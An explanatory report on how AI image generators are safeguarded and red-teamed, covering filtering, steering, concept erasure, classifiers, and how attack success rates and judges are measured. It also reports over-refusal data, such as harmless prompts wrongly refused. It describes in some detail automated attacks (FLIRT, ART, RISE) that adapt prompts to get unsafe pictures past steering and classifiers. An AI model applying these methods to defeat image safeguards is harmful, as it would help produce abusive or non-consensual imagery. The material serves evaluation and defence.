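# Safety features in AI image generators and whether public release should wait for robustness testing

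## How image models are protected and released

An AI image generator, or image model, makes or edits pictures from written instructions, sometimes starting from a photo the user uploads. Companies such as OpenAI and Google offer image models through apps and paid programming interfaces, while other developers publish the model files for anyone to download. Because people can use image models to make pictures that the law or the developer's rules prohibit, developers add safety features, meaning any measures meant to stop a model from producing such pictures.

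Developers who test an image model's safety features usually find that some prohibited pictures still get through, and someone must then decide whether to release the model. OpenAI made that decision in 2026 with ChatGPT Images 2.5. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a test in which OpenAI ran prompts designed to produce prohibited pictures through the complete system. No safeguard blocked the unsafe pictures produced by 1.09% of the prompts for one of the product's two models and 1.41% for the other. OpenAI released both models. The prompts were deliberately difficult, so the percentages do not describe ordinary use. Whether they are low enough depends on what the pictures show, how many people will try to get them, and how much the developer can fix later. Critics and developers disagree over whether release should wait for robustness testing, which measures how well safeguards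 hold up against people trying to defeat them.

Five kinds of picture cause most of the concern. Non-consensual intimate imagery consists of sexual or nude pictures of a real person made or shared without their consent. A model that edits photos can produce it from an ordinary portrait, and users of xAI's chatbot Grok did this on a large scale in early 2026. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) covers sexually explicit depictions of anyone under 18, including AI-generated ones. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) describes harm to the reputation and mental health of the children depicted, renewed victimization of abuse survivors, and obstruction of investigations into real cases. The other three kinds are graphic violence, hateful images, and deceptive political images, such as a realistic photo of an event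 that never happened.

CSAM is prohibited in every context, but whether some other content is allowed depends heavily on context. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), users may generally depict violence in fiction and may show hateful symbols for critical or educational purposes. A safety feature for violence or hate therefore has to separate permitted images from prohibited ones that can look much the same.

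### From request to picture

Most safety research on image models concerns diffusion models, such as the openly published Stable Diffusion family. To train one, developers add random noise to captioned pictures and teach a network to predict that noise. To make a picture, the model starts from pure noise and subtracts a little of the predicted noise at each step until a clean image remains. A text encoder converts the user's prompt into numbers that influence each prediction. Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt can produce an acceptable picture on one attempt and a prohibited one on the next.

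The prompt takes effect through a calculation called guidance. At every step the network makes one noise prediction without the prompt, *n₀*, and another with it, *nₚ*. The model then uses

*n₀ + s × (nₚ − n₀)*,

where *s* sets how strongly the picture follows the prompt.

Some image models work differently. OpenAI describes its 4o image generator as autoregressive, meaning it builds a picture piece by piece, with each piece depending on those before it, inside the same model that handles the chat. Methods that alter noise predictions do not apply to autoregressive models, but checks on the request and the finished picture work with either design.

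### Filtering the training data

The training data is the first place developers can intervene. Removing child sexual abuse material from it is not enough, because a model trained on both pictures of children and adult sexual content may still be able to combine the two. Child-safety organizations therefore recommend removing pictures of children from datasets that include adult sexual content.

Creţu and colleagues tested more than 20 automated ways of finding children in captioned pictures. The best one found 93.9% of them, but it also wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures that contained no child. In the billion-picture datasets common in this field, it would miss millions of images of children.

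They then trained small models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. Because running this experiment on CSAM would be illegal, they used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. The filtered models still had a high probability of producing a child wearing glasses within 12 prompts, although the children looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models. Briefly training the filtered models further on ordinary pictures of children removed most of the remaining difficulty. The researchers concluded that current filtering gives limited protection when the developer keeps the model files private and none when the files are public. Glasses are an imperfect substitute for sexual content, but the detector's misses do not depend on the substitute.

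Filtering can make a model worse at harmless requests without making it refuse them. The filtered models had trouble drawing playgrounds, and they were less likely to draw young women when asked for a "woman" or a "mother." Broader filtering can protect better but limit the model more. Creţu and colleagues cite an earlier model whose developers removed all pictures of people and then could not get it to draw a person. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 filtered more narrowly, leaving out pictures with high scores for sexual content, but other researchers still obtained explicit images from it.

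### Changing the model itself

Developers can also alter how a trained model generates. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, proposed steering each picture away from unsafe content while it forms. They wrote a list of unwanted concepts, including hate, violence and nudity, and had the network make a third noise prediction, *nᵤ*, from that list. The calculation becomes

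*n₀ + s × (nₚ − n₀ − g)*, with *g = m × (nᵤ − n₀)*.

The term *g* pushes the picture away from the listed concepts. The multiplier *m* applies separately to each element of the prediction. It is zero wherever *nₚ* exceeds *nᵤ* by a set threshold, so the correction acts only where the prompt seems to lead toward unsafe content. A higher threshold means more correction. The method can also leave the first few steps uncorrected, which preserves the overall composition.

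Steering requires no retraining. The researchers offered four strengths because they reasoned that a professional artist and a four-year-old need different settings. However, steering relies on what the model has already learned about the listed concepts, and Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues (2023) still obtained unsafe pictures at all four strengths in *FLIRT*.

In *Keep It CALM*, Park, Lee and Shim (2026) offer an explanation for why methods of this type either miss unsafe content or damage harmless pictures. They studied the numerical representations that text encoders produce for seven categories of unsafe language, including hate, self-harm and violence. The categories had no more in common with one another than unrelated harmless subjects did. When they built an "unsafe region" from six categories, it covered the seventh poorly, and enlarging it distorted nearby harmless subjects. In a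 related test, a simple classifier recognized 94.5% of unsafe terms but wrongly flagged 27% of harmless terms from neighboring subjects such as medical emergencies, historical conflict and combat sports, compared with 3.4% of ordinary harmless terms. These findings apply most directly to methods that delete a fixed region from the text representation, but Safe Latent Diffusion also depends on one reusable notion of what is unsafe. Park and colleagues propose correcting each prompt only for the categories it involves.

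Concept removal, also called concept erasure, goes further and edits the model so that it can no longer draw a chosen subject. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) applied six removal methods to Stable Diffusion and tested them on everyday objects such as cars and couches, generating four pictures for each of 5,056 prompts. Before editing, the model drew the requested object about 92% of the time. After removal, the erased object still appeared in 23% to 35% of tests, depending on the method. The success rate for objects that should have been unaffected fell from about 92% to between 53% and 68%. Removing a broad concept often left specific examples of it intact, so a model without "vehicle" could still draw a car. The study used old models and tested household objects rather than sexual or violent content, but it shows that concepts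 are not cleanly separated inside the model.

A newer option is to train the model to answer a prohibited request with an allowed picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) compares the standard mode with a "thinking" mode that has this training. On the same hostile prompts, 22.0% of the standard mode's pictures broke the rules before any filter acted, compared with 6.7% of the thinking mode's.

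### Checking requests and finished pictures

A prompt filter checks the written request before the model makes anything. It takes little computing power and can stop openly prohibited requests, but it cannot detect when a harmless-looking request will produce a prohibited picture. An output classifier checks the finished picture and blocks it if it looks prohibited, however the request was worded. It can miss pictures that are harmful because of their context, such as an ordinary-looking fake photo of a politician.

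OpenAI measured how much the prompt layer and the image layer add to each other. In the standard-mode test, an automated grader judged 685 pictures to be violations. The prompt layer caught 77.2% of them and the image layer caught 87.3%. Together they caught 96.1%, which left 27 pictures that neither layer stopped. If the layers erred independently, about 20 pictures would have passed both. In thinking mode, the same calculation gives 56, and the actual number was 58. The layers' errors were therefore roughly independent, which is why a second layer helped so much. This result applies to a fixed set of prompts, whereas a person who keeps adjusting a request until it passes both checks is searching for the cases where both fail.

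Both kinds of check also block legitimate requests. In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote harmless prompts that superficially resemble prohibited ones, paired them with harmful versions, and sent both sets to four image models, one of them through two interfaces. They counted a response to a harmful prompt as safe if the system refused or if at least two of three AI judges found the picture harmless.

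| System | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 19.5% |
| DALL-E 3, programming interface | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 62.2% |
| DALL-E 3, in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 82.5% |

The researchers chose the harmless prompts because they were likely to trigger refusals, so the middle column greatly overstates how often an ordinary user would get one. The models are also old, but the pattern is still useful. Systems that blocked more harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones, yet DALL-E 3 through its programming interface did better than Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro on both counts. Making a filter stricter lets fewer harmful requests through but refuses more harmless ones, while a better filter can reduce both errors.

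The type of check also affected which mistakes a system made. FLUX1.1 Pro, which relied on an output classifier for explicit material, refused 86.5% of the harmless prompts that touched on violence but only 10% of the harmful prompts that invaded someone's privacy. Among prompts about illegal activities, FLUX1.1 Pro and DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT refused more harmless ones than harmful ones, which neither a strict nor a lenient policy can justify.

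How much an extra safety layer increases wrongful refusals depends heavily on who writes the prompts. OpenAI tested its 4o image generator with prompt and output blocking alone, then again with the chat model also able to refuse. On prompts from outside testers, the extra layer lowered unsafe results from 4.5% to 2.9% and raised wrongful refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%. On prompts that resembled real use, both rates barely changed, with unsafe results falling from 7.1% to 6.8% and wrongful refusals rising from 0.4% to 0.7%.

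Wrongful refusals can also offend people. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, OpenAI's head of model behavior recalls that the company's system used to refuse to make a person in a picture look heavier or more Asian, which implied there was something wrong with being either.

Sometimes a developer accepts such errors on purpose. OpenAI built a classifier to detect realistic pictures of children among uploaded photos and tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children. In testing, it detected 97% of the realistic pictures of children, but one in five of the pictures it flagged were not in that category. OpenAI warned that the classifier would sometimes mistake young-looking adults for children.

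### Monitoring accounts

Hosted services can also look for misuse across a user's whole history. For CSAM, the standard tool is hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of each uploaded picture with fingerprints of known abuse material. OpenAI rejects confirmed matches, bans the account, and reports the matches to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such reports. Hash matching cannot find new material, including anything an image model has just generated, so developers need separate classifiers for that. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for companies that use its models, lists hash matching and classifiers separately. According to Tech Policy Press, fewer than five commercial classifiers exist for previously unknown CSAM.

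Monitoring is most useful against people who try repeatedly, because a series of requests can reveal an intention that no single request does. It does little to stop someone who succeeds on the first attempt, and it often acts only after the image has been generated. Wrongly flagging a user is also more serious than wrongly blocking one request, since the user may lose their account.

### Red teaming and the attack success rate

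Developers look for gaps in these protections by red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail. The testers may be employees, outside experts or other AI models that generate attacks automatically. OpenAI has used outside testers since it launched DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Red teaming is good at finding unexpected kinds of failure but much less useful for measuring risk. In its *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024), a submission to the US standards agency, OpenAI acknowledged that red teaming alone cannot establish how likely a model is to produce harmful content or how severe the harm would be.

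The usual measurement is the attack success rate, the share of test attempts that produce a prohibited picture. The figure means little unless the tester states what counts as an attempt and a success. Suppose a tester sends 100 prompts and asks for four pictures each time. Of the 400 pictures, 12 are prohibited, and they come from 10 different prompts. The attack success rate is 3% if each picture counts as an attempt, but 10% if each prompt counts as an attempt and one prohibited picture is enough for success. If all 12 had come from three prompts, both rates would be 3%.

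Published results also depend on how violations are counted. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) re-scored the output of an earlier attack method and found violations for 5 of 75 prompts, or 6.7%, but in only 2.9% of the pictures. The choice of judge, the program or person that decides whether a picture counts as a violation, made a larger difference. The same run had succeeded on 55 of the 75 prompts according to the earlier method's own judge.

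The failure rate also depends on the denominator. In the Images 2.0 test, 27 violating pictures passed both of OpenAI's filters. That is 3.9% of the violations, which is how often the filters missed one, and 0.9% of all the pictures in the test, which is how often the whole system let one through on that set of prompts.

### What a developer can repair after release

How much a missed failure matters depends partly on how the model is released. In a hosted release, the public uses the model through the developer's servers, so the developer can quickly tighten a filter, replace the model, suspend accounts or shut the service down. These measures can't recall pictures that users have already saved and shared, so they come too late for a person depicted in an intimate image.

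A staged release widens access in steps, with testing and monitoring between them. This limits how many people can exploit a flaw before the developer finds it. Developers can also release features in stages. When OpenAI launched 4o image generation, it blocked edits to uploaded realistic images of children and said it would consider later whether it could allow them safely.

In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's files, which anyone can then run and alter. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot withdraw the copies that people already have. Prompt filters, output classifiers and account monitoring work only if whoever runs the model keeps them. Stable Diffusion came with an output classifier, but in 2022 Schramowski and colleagues found that a public website running the model would generate pictures that the classifier was supposed to withhold. The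 effects of data filtering and concept removal are part of the model itself, but further training can undo them, as the experiment on child filtering showed. A developer can keep a model on its own servers for a trial period before deciding whether to publish the files. Tests meant to inform that decision have to cover the model without its filters and after further training, since some users will run it that way.

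## Experiments on research models with added safety features

Anyone can download Stable Diffusion, so researchers can run it on their own computers, switch safety features on or off, and make thousands of attempts to bypass them without losing an account. Much of the early evidence about safety features therefore comes from this family of models. The main experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since released newer models. The experiments remain useful because they showed that a safety feature can perform well on a fixed list of prompts but much worse against an attacker that learns from each attempt.

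### Fixed prompts and an attacker that learns

Schramowski and colleagues developed Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers a picture away from unwanted concepts as it forms, and tested it on 4,703 prompts that people had written for Stable Diffusion. They collected the prompts by searching a public gallery for subjects such as hate, violence and sexual content. They generated ten pictures from each prompt and ran two automatic classifiers on the results, Q16 for a wide range of disturbing content and NudeNet for sexually explicit content. At least one classifier flagged 39% of the pictures from plain Stable Diffusion 1.4. As the researchers raised the steering from weak to maximum, the share fell to 29%, 19%, 13% and 9%. They believed most of the remaining 9% were false alarms, and they wrote that strong enough settings could reduce unsafe pictures to zero.

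Nobody had written those prompts to defeat the steering. In 2023 Mehrabi and colleagues, a team at Amazon, tested the same model and the same four strengths with an attacker that could adapt. Their method, FLIRT (short for Feedback Loop In-context Red Teaming), uses a small language model to write the prompts. The researchers gave it an instruction and four example prompts, and each round then had four steps:

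1. The language model wrote a new prompt modeled on the examples.
2. The image model made a picture from it.
3. Q16 and NudeNet each estimated the probability that the picture was unsafe. The attempt succeeded if either classifier flagged the picture.
4. After a success, the new prompt could replace one of the examples, so later prompts built on what had worked.

The researchers never retrained the language model, so it improved only through better examples. They compared several rules for the last step. Under the rule they call scoring, an example's score is the sum of the two classifiers' probabilities for its picture, and a new prompt replaces the lowest-scoring example if it scores higher. They also ran an older method, which generates 1,000 prompts, selects examples from them, favoring those that worked, and then generates 1,000 more without further feedback.

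Each FLIRT attack ran for 1,000 rounds from each of three starting sets, and the table gives averages over the three. The last column shows the lowest and highest possible number of different successful prompts, given the two figures before it.

| Model | Older method, success rate | Scoring, success rate | Scoring, unique prompts | Scoring, different successful prompts per 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
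| Stable Diffusion 1.4, no steering | 33.6% | 85.2% | 57.1% | 423–571 |
| Weak steering | 34.4% | 79.4% | 71.6% | 510–716 |
| Medium steering | 23.9% | 90.8% | 30.8% | 216–308 |
| Strong steering | 18.6% | 84.6% | 38.1% | 227–381 |
| Maximum steering | 14.1% | 41.0% | 88.8% | 298–410 |

Steering worked fairly well against the older method, with the maximum setting cutting the success rate by more than half. Against the scoring method, only the maximum setting made a clear difference. The success rate was higher with medium steering than with none, but this is weak evidence that steering backfired, because results varied widely between starting sets. The standard deviation was 13.5 percentage points for the plain model and 7.6 for medium steering.

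The 41.0% at maximum strength is not an upper limit either, since a different rule for updating the examples reached 46.7%. When the researchers replaced the attacking language model with a larger one, Falcon, and ran it from a single starting set, scoring succeeded 77.1% of the time. A success rate therefore applies only to the attacker and model tested, and a better attacker can raise it even if the model stays the same.

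With the same image model and maximum setting, the same two classifiers flagged 9% of pictures in the developers' own test, which used a fixed list, and 41% under attack. Some of the increase may be harmless pictures that the classifiers wrongly flagged, because the attacker was searching for high classifier scores. The definition of "unsafe" was also broad, covering pictures that might be "offensive, insulting, threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety," many of which a developer's rules would allow. Even so, the attack undermines the developers' claim that strong steering could eliminate unsafe pictures, because their test included no one trying to get around the steering.

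### Many successes can come from few weaknesses

The highest success rate in the table, 90.8%, is less informative about the medium setting than it seems, because only 30.8% of the prompts were unique. In every 1,000 attempts, about 908 succeeded, but the language model wrote only about 308 different prompts and repeated them in the other 692 attempts. The successes therefore came from at most 308 different prompts, and from as few as 216 if every repeat succeeded.

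At maximum strength, the attack succeeded less than half as often but rarely repeated a prompt, so its 410 successes came from at least 298 different prompts. Despite its much lower success rate, this version may have exposed more different prompts. The older method also looks better when judged by the number of different prompts. At medium strength, its success rate was about a quarter of scoring's, but its 239 successes came from at least 226 different prompts, a number within the possible range for scoring.

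Mehrabi and colleagues attribute the repetition to the scoring method. Once the language model has found an effective prompt, it keeps producing the same prompt or close variants. The repetition was most extreme in a run that used another language model, BLOOM, against weak steering. The success rate was 86.6%, but only 3.9% of the prompts were unique, so about 866 successes came from at most 39 prompts. Blocking those prompts would eliminate every success in that run but might leave the underlying weaknesses in place.

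Counting unique prompts still overstates the number of weaknesses, because two differently worded prompts can exploit the same one. FLIRT's success rates do not show how many separate weaknesses a model has. To count them, testers need to group the successful prompts by cause, such as a subject that the steering handles badly or a type of picture that a classifier does not recognize.

The researchers could make the attacker more varied by changing what it was rewarded for. They scored each set of examples as

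*E + λ × D*,

where *E* measures how unsafe the resulting pictures were, *D* measures how much the examples differ in meaning, and *λ* sets the importance of variety. Raising *λ* produced more varied prompts but fewer successes. Another version of the attack kept most of its original examples and replaced only the newest. At medium strength it succeeded 56.3% of the time with 95.1% unique prompts, which means at least 514 different successful prompts. For a developer looking for things to fix, that run was more useful than the one that succeeded 90.8% of the time.

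Researchers who build automated attackers for language models also struggle to make attacks both varied and effective, which Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) call a core challenge in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. They first generate a varied list of goals, then train an attacker to pursue each one. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) also lists variety as a requirement for an automated attacker, even when the goal stays the same. Variety matters because, according to *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), a model trained to resist a repetitive attacker is exposed to only a narrow range of failures and learns to defend against only those.

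### Adding the built-in classifier and reusing prompts

The runs in the table left Stable Diffusion's built-in output classifier off. Mehrabi and colleagues repeated the attack with it on, but from only one starting set. Comparing those results with the three-set averages would be misleading, since the plain model would appear to become slightly less safe with the classifier than without it. The same starting set gives a fairer comparison:

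| Model | Scoring, classifier off | Scoring, classifier on |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 93.2% | 86.3% |
| Weak steering | 84.7% | 79.6% |
| Medium steering | 82.0% | 57.3% |
| Strong steering | 86.8% | 55.0% |
| Maximum steering | 36.2% | 23.4% |

The success rate fell for every version, most for medium and strong steering. The exact size of each drop is uncertain because there was only one starting set. The results also varied with the attack method. Against maximum steering with the classifier on, a different update rule succeeded 77.7% of the time, although only 17.5% of its prompts were unique. Adding a second safety feature helped against the scoring attack, but the two features together did not reliably stop attacks.

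The researchers also tested whether prompts that succeeded against one version would work on another. Of those that succeeded on the plain model, 84.6% also succeeded with medium steering, 72.1% with strong steering and 54.7% with maximum steering. A developer who strengthens a safety feature therefore cannot assume that old attacks have stopped working and should run them again. However, if the set included repeated prompts, a few of them could account for many of the successes on the steered versions. All five versions shared an underlying model, so these figures do not show whether the prompts would work on another company's product.

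### Unsafe pictures from harmless-looking requests

Many of FLIRT's prompts openly asked for disturbing pictures, so a good prompt filter might have blocked them. Mehrabi and colleagues checked the prompts with Perspective, a tool that rates how toxic text is. It rated as toxic 82.7% of the prompts generated by the scoring method for the plain model, but only 1.2% of those generated for the version with strong steering, where the attack still succeeded 86.8% of the time. However, toxic language is a poor guide to what a picture will show, because a calm description of a bloody scene may contain no abusive words. Li and colleagues (2024) left FLIRT out of their comparisons in *ART* because they considered all of its prompts harmful on their face.

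Li and colleagues studied whether people might get unsafe pictures without intending to. They built an automated tester from two AI models. One wrote a prompt, and the other examined the resulting picture and suggested changes to bring it closer to a chosen category of harm. The researchers kept only the prompts that four text classifiers all rated harmless. They made five pictures from each of these prompts and ran six image classifiers on them. A prompt counted as successful if any image classifier flagged any of its pictures.

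The tester wrote 1,785 prompts for each image model, 255 in each of seven categories. It succeeded with 56.25% of them on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 57.87% on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 63.31% on the larger Stable Diffusion XL. These rates treat prompts rejected by the text classifiers as failures. Of the prompts for version 1.5 that passed the text check, 64% led to at least one flagged picture. On the same model, only 6.3% of 255 captions from a standard collection of everyday photos succeeded, and the researchers attributed most of those cases to oversensitive classifiers.

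The counting method makes the rates look high. With five pictures per prompt, a 19% chance of a flag on each picture would produce a success rate of about 64%, if the chance were the same for every prompt and independent for every picture. The categories were also broad. Li and colleagues note that many successes for violence and illegal activity involved guns, wars and ruins, which plenty of people have good reasons to depict.

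The researchers also left out safety features such as concept removal and output classifiers because they wanted to test the models themselves. But they used Stable Diffusion's built-in classifier as one of their six judges, which gives an idea of what it would have blocked. For version 1.5, it flagged 78 pictures in the sexual category but only 13 to 25 in each of the other six categories, where Q16 flagged 203 to 400. The built-in classifier evidently covers little beyond sexual content, which may help explain why so many of FLIRT's attacks succeeded with it switched on.

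Filtering the training data did not solve the problem either. Harmless-looking prompts in the sexual category succeeded 61.7% of the time on Stable Diffusion 2.1, which was trained on filtered data, and 61.1% of the time on version 1.5. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of filtering.

A later experiment, *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026), isolated the effect of filtering by training the same image model several times on data containing different shares of unsafe pictures. On hostile prompts, 28.2% of the generated pictures were unsafe when 5% of the training data was unsafe, compared with 18.3% when the researchers had removed every picture their classifier flagged. They suspect that unsafe pictures still appeared after filtering because the model can combine elements of individually safe pictures into an unsafe one. Further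 training on a small set of entirely safe pictures also weakened the benefit of filtering, raising the filtered model's unsafe share from 16.6% to 25.3% across the whole test, which also included some harmless prompts.

### How often ordinary users would see a failure

The ART experiment shows that some harmless-looking prompts produce unsafe images and that an automated search can find many of them. Its success rates do not measure how often this happens in normal use, because the tester spent up to 50 rounds moving its prompts toward a harmful subject, which someone making an ordinary request would not do.

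There is also some evidence that people write such requests on their own. To train their tester, Li and colleagues collected 8,183 different user-written prompts from a public gallery. Each prompt had passed three text classifiers but had produced at least one flagged picture. The researchers found these prompts by searching for keywords related to harm, so the collection cannot be used to estimate how common they are among all requests.

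Friedrich and colleagues come closer to an estimate. They tested each of their models on 1,000 harmless prompts and 9,000 hostile ones. The harmless prompts produced 5 to 15 unsafe pictures per model, or about 1%, regardless of how much unsafe material the training data contained. The researchers consider a rate this low indistinguishable from classifier error. The hostile prompts produced unsafe pictures 18% to 29% of the time. These results are compatible with ART's because Li and colleagues searched specifically for harmless-looking prompts that would fail, while Friedrich and colleagues measured the failure rate across a set of harmless prompts.

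Even the 1% figure cannot be applied directly to a public service, because its users send a different mix of requests and its developer may add other safeguards. A low rate can still matter on a large service. If a service produced ten million pictures a day, with 1% flagged and only one in ten of those actually unsafe, it would generate 10,000 unsafe pictures daily.

These differences also prevent direct comparisons between the headline figures, so they cannot show which model was safer or which attack was stronger. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them accurately. They give the example of a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. FLIRT's 85.2% on Stable Diffusion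 1.4 and ART's 56.25% on version 1.5 also measure different things. FLIRT counted individual attempts and used two classifiers, whereas ART gave each prompt five chances, used six classifiers and required harmless wording.

### What follows for practical use

Mehrabi and colleagues conclude that Stable Diffusion's vulnerability, even with enhanced safety features, raises "concerns on their robustness in practical uses." Whether the vulnerability justifies those concerns depends on how people use the model.

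The findings apply to open-weight releases because anyone can run the exact configuration that the researchers attacked. The attack also required few resources, since a small, freely available language model wrote the prompts. On the model without added safety features, the attack's scoring method succeeded more than 40% of the time even when none of its starting examples produced an unsafe image on its own.

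Friedrich and colleagues ran their mostly hostile prompts on 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026 and found that the share of unsafe pictures rose by about six percentage points a year. They caution that weaker safeguards need not be the cause. More capable models draw the requested content more realistically, which can make classifiers flag more pictures, and some developers aim to prevent only illegal content.

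The experiments justify further testing of a hosted release but give little indication of the likely result. FLIRT's main runs had no prompt filter, no output classifier and no account monitoring, which could catch hundreds of nearly identical requests. Attackers could respond by spreading requests over many accounts or looking for less conspicuous prompts, and FLIRT did not test how well attackers or defenders would do.

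Amazon later adapted FLIRT to test its own Nova models, according to *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025). Human testers supplied the starting prompts, and the automated attacker looked for both prohibited responses and wrongful refusals. The original experiment supports this use well, because a developer can learn from each failure without knowing how often the public would encounter it. Amazon also runs separate moderation models on requests and outputs, partly so that it can respond quickly to newly discovered gaps.

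Li and colleagues tried some of ART's prompts on two commercial systems, DALL-E 3 and Midjourney. Both produced some unsafe pictures despite their additional safeguards. DALL-E 3's unsafe pictures were milder than Stable Diffusion's, and Midjourney was stricter about sexual content than about violence. The researchers published examples but did not report how often the prompts produced unsafe pictures.

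## Failure rates measured on commercial image generators

Commercial image generators are harder to attack than Stable Diffusion, and their failures are harder to measure. OpenAI and Google train their models to avoid prohibited pictures and add prompt filters and output classifiers, so most attacks fail. When real violations are rare, a judge that wrongly flags even a few harmless pictures can make a product look several times less safe than it is.

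In September 2026, Kharlapenko and colleagues at the company White Circle published a study of this problem and a new automated attack called RISE. They compared commonly used judges with human reviewers, rescored earlier attacks, and measured how often RISE could get nude pictures from current products. White Circle has a commercial interest in the subject. According to SiliconANGLE's *White Circle raises $11M to help companies secure and monitor AI model* (2026), it sells safeguards and monitoring for AI systems, and its investors include OpenAI's head of developer experience.

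### Precision and recall

A judge can miss a real violation or flag a harmless picture. Recall is the share of real violations it flags, and precision is the share of flagged pictures that are real violations.

One of the study's test sets shows why both matter. It contained 189 pictures from attempts to make DALL-E 3, an older OpenAI model, produce nudity. Human reviewers found clear violations in 53 of them. The table shows how five automatic judges did on the same pictures, with approximate counts calculated from the published percentages.

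| Judge | Pictures flagged | Real violations among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 6 | 4 | 67% | 8% |
| CLIP-NSFW | 24 | 6 | 25% | 11% |
| Q16 | 111 | 30 | 27% | 57% |
| InternVL2 | 120 | 42 | 35% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the team's instructions | 55 | 37 | 67% | 70% |

NudeNet flagged six pictures, four of them correctly, and missed the other 49 violations. InternVL2 found most of the violations but also flagged about 78 pictures that the reviewers did not count as violations. A researcher relying on NudeNet would conclude that the violation rate was 3%, and one relying on InternVL2 would conclude that it was 63%, compared with the reviewers' 28%.

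The size of the error also depends on how often the system really fails. Chouldechova and colleagues express the relationship as

*measured rate = r × a + f × (1 − a)*,

where *a* is the true attack success rate, *r* is the judge's recall, and *f* is the share of harmless results that it wrongly flags. Suppose a judge catches 70% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of harmless pictures. If a poorly protected system really fails 40% of the time, the judge will report about 31%. If a well-protected system fails 1% of the time, the same judge will report 5.7%, and nearly nine in ten of its flags will be wrong. A judge that works tolerably on Stable Diffusion can therefore be nearly useless on a commercial product.

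Two equally safe systems can also appear to have different failure rates. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both systems fail 50% of the time and the judge labels 80% of each system's results correctly. But the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, so the measured failure rates are 60% for one and 46% for the other.

### Checking judges against people

Kharlapenko and colleagues collected human labels for about 1,300 pictures across several products and categories of harm. Reviewers labeled each picture as no or weak violation, borderline, or explicit violation, and only explicit violations counted as successes.

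The reviewers were members of the research team, and they worked without detailed rules or examples. The researchers used Fleiss' kappa to measure agreement among the reviewers. Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree completely. For nudity, it ranged from 0.46 to 0.57, which is moderate agreement. The human labels are a better standard than the older classifiers, but outside reviewers following a published rulebook would have provided stronger evidence.

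The team also built its own judge from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that can interpret pictures. They wrote a strict definition of each kind of violation, had Gemini score every picture from 0 to 1, and flagged those that scored at least 0.7. After early trials they revised the definitions to correct recurring mistakes, then kept them unchanged for the reported comparisons.

The researchers tested how well the judges detected nudity in images from OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and newer GPT-Image-2, and from Google's Nano Banana Pro and Nano Banana 2. NudeNet found only 5% to 24% of the violations, depending on the product. InternVL2 found 79% to 95%, but most of its flags were wrong for every product. Gemini found 70% to 91%, but 32% to 49% of its flags were wrong, so the researchers used it to find likely violations and had people confirm them.

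Q16 made different mistakes on the two products. On Nano Banana Pro, it found 81% of the violations with a precision of 16%, whereas on GPT-Image-2 it found 19% with a precision of 80%. The GPT-Image-2 percentages are rough because that set contained 21 violations. Still, a comparison of the two products based on Q16 would reflect the classifier's errors more than the products' safety.

The older judges did better on Leonardo.ai, a commercial generator that was much easier to attack. NudeNet found 55% of the violations there, with a precision of 88%. A likely explanation is that the filters in better-protected products already remove the obvious nudity that classifiers like NudeNet recognize, leaving mostly pictures that such classifiers miss.

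Gemini's recall is probably somewhat overstated because the researchers chose pictures for the main nudity set partly by their Gemini scores and included extra high-scoring ones. Violations that Gemini had scored low were therefore less likely to be in the set and be counted as misses.

A more capable AI model is not always a better judge. Of 582 sexual-content pictures, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused or failed to score 261, and GPT-4.1 refused 242. Gemini 3.1 Pro applied the definition so strictly that it found only 30% of the violations. Other capable models agreed with the team's Gemini judge on 75% to 84% of the pictures, which is some evidence that the judge's results do not depend on one model's peculiarities.

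### Rescoring earlier attacks

Earlier researchers had reported high success rates on DALL-E 3, including 31.33% for a method called RPG-RT and 85.71% for one called FGPI. Kharlapenko and colleagues reran or rebuilt several of these methods and rescored the results.

A test of RPG-RT on DALL-E 3 used 33 prompts and 990 attempts. With NudeNet as the judge, 17 prompts succeeded, or 52%. With Gemini as the judge, three pictures contained violations, or 0.3% of the attempts. These percentages exaggerate the difference between the judges, because the first is a share of prompts and the second is a share of attempts. Three pictures can come from at most three prompts, so the rate per prompt was no more than 9% with Gemini, compared with 52% with NudeNet.

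The mismatch was even clearer for an older method, curiosity-driven red teaming. On a local test system, its success rate was 100% according to the classifier that guided it and 0% according to Gemini. The method had learned to produce pictures that the classifier flagged, but none of them met the stricter definition of a violation.

A poor judge can also hide real weaknesses by steering the attack toward the wrong pictures. When the researchers used Gemini as the judge to guide the curiosity-driven method, its success rate rose from 0% to 13.0%. RPG-RT's rose from 0.3% to 1.7% of pictures on DALL-E 3. The original judges had made the attacks less effective as well as overstating their success.

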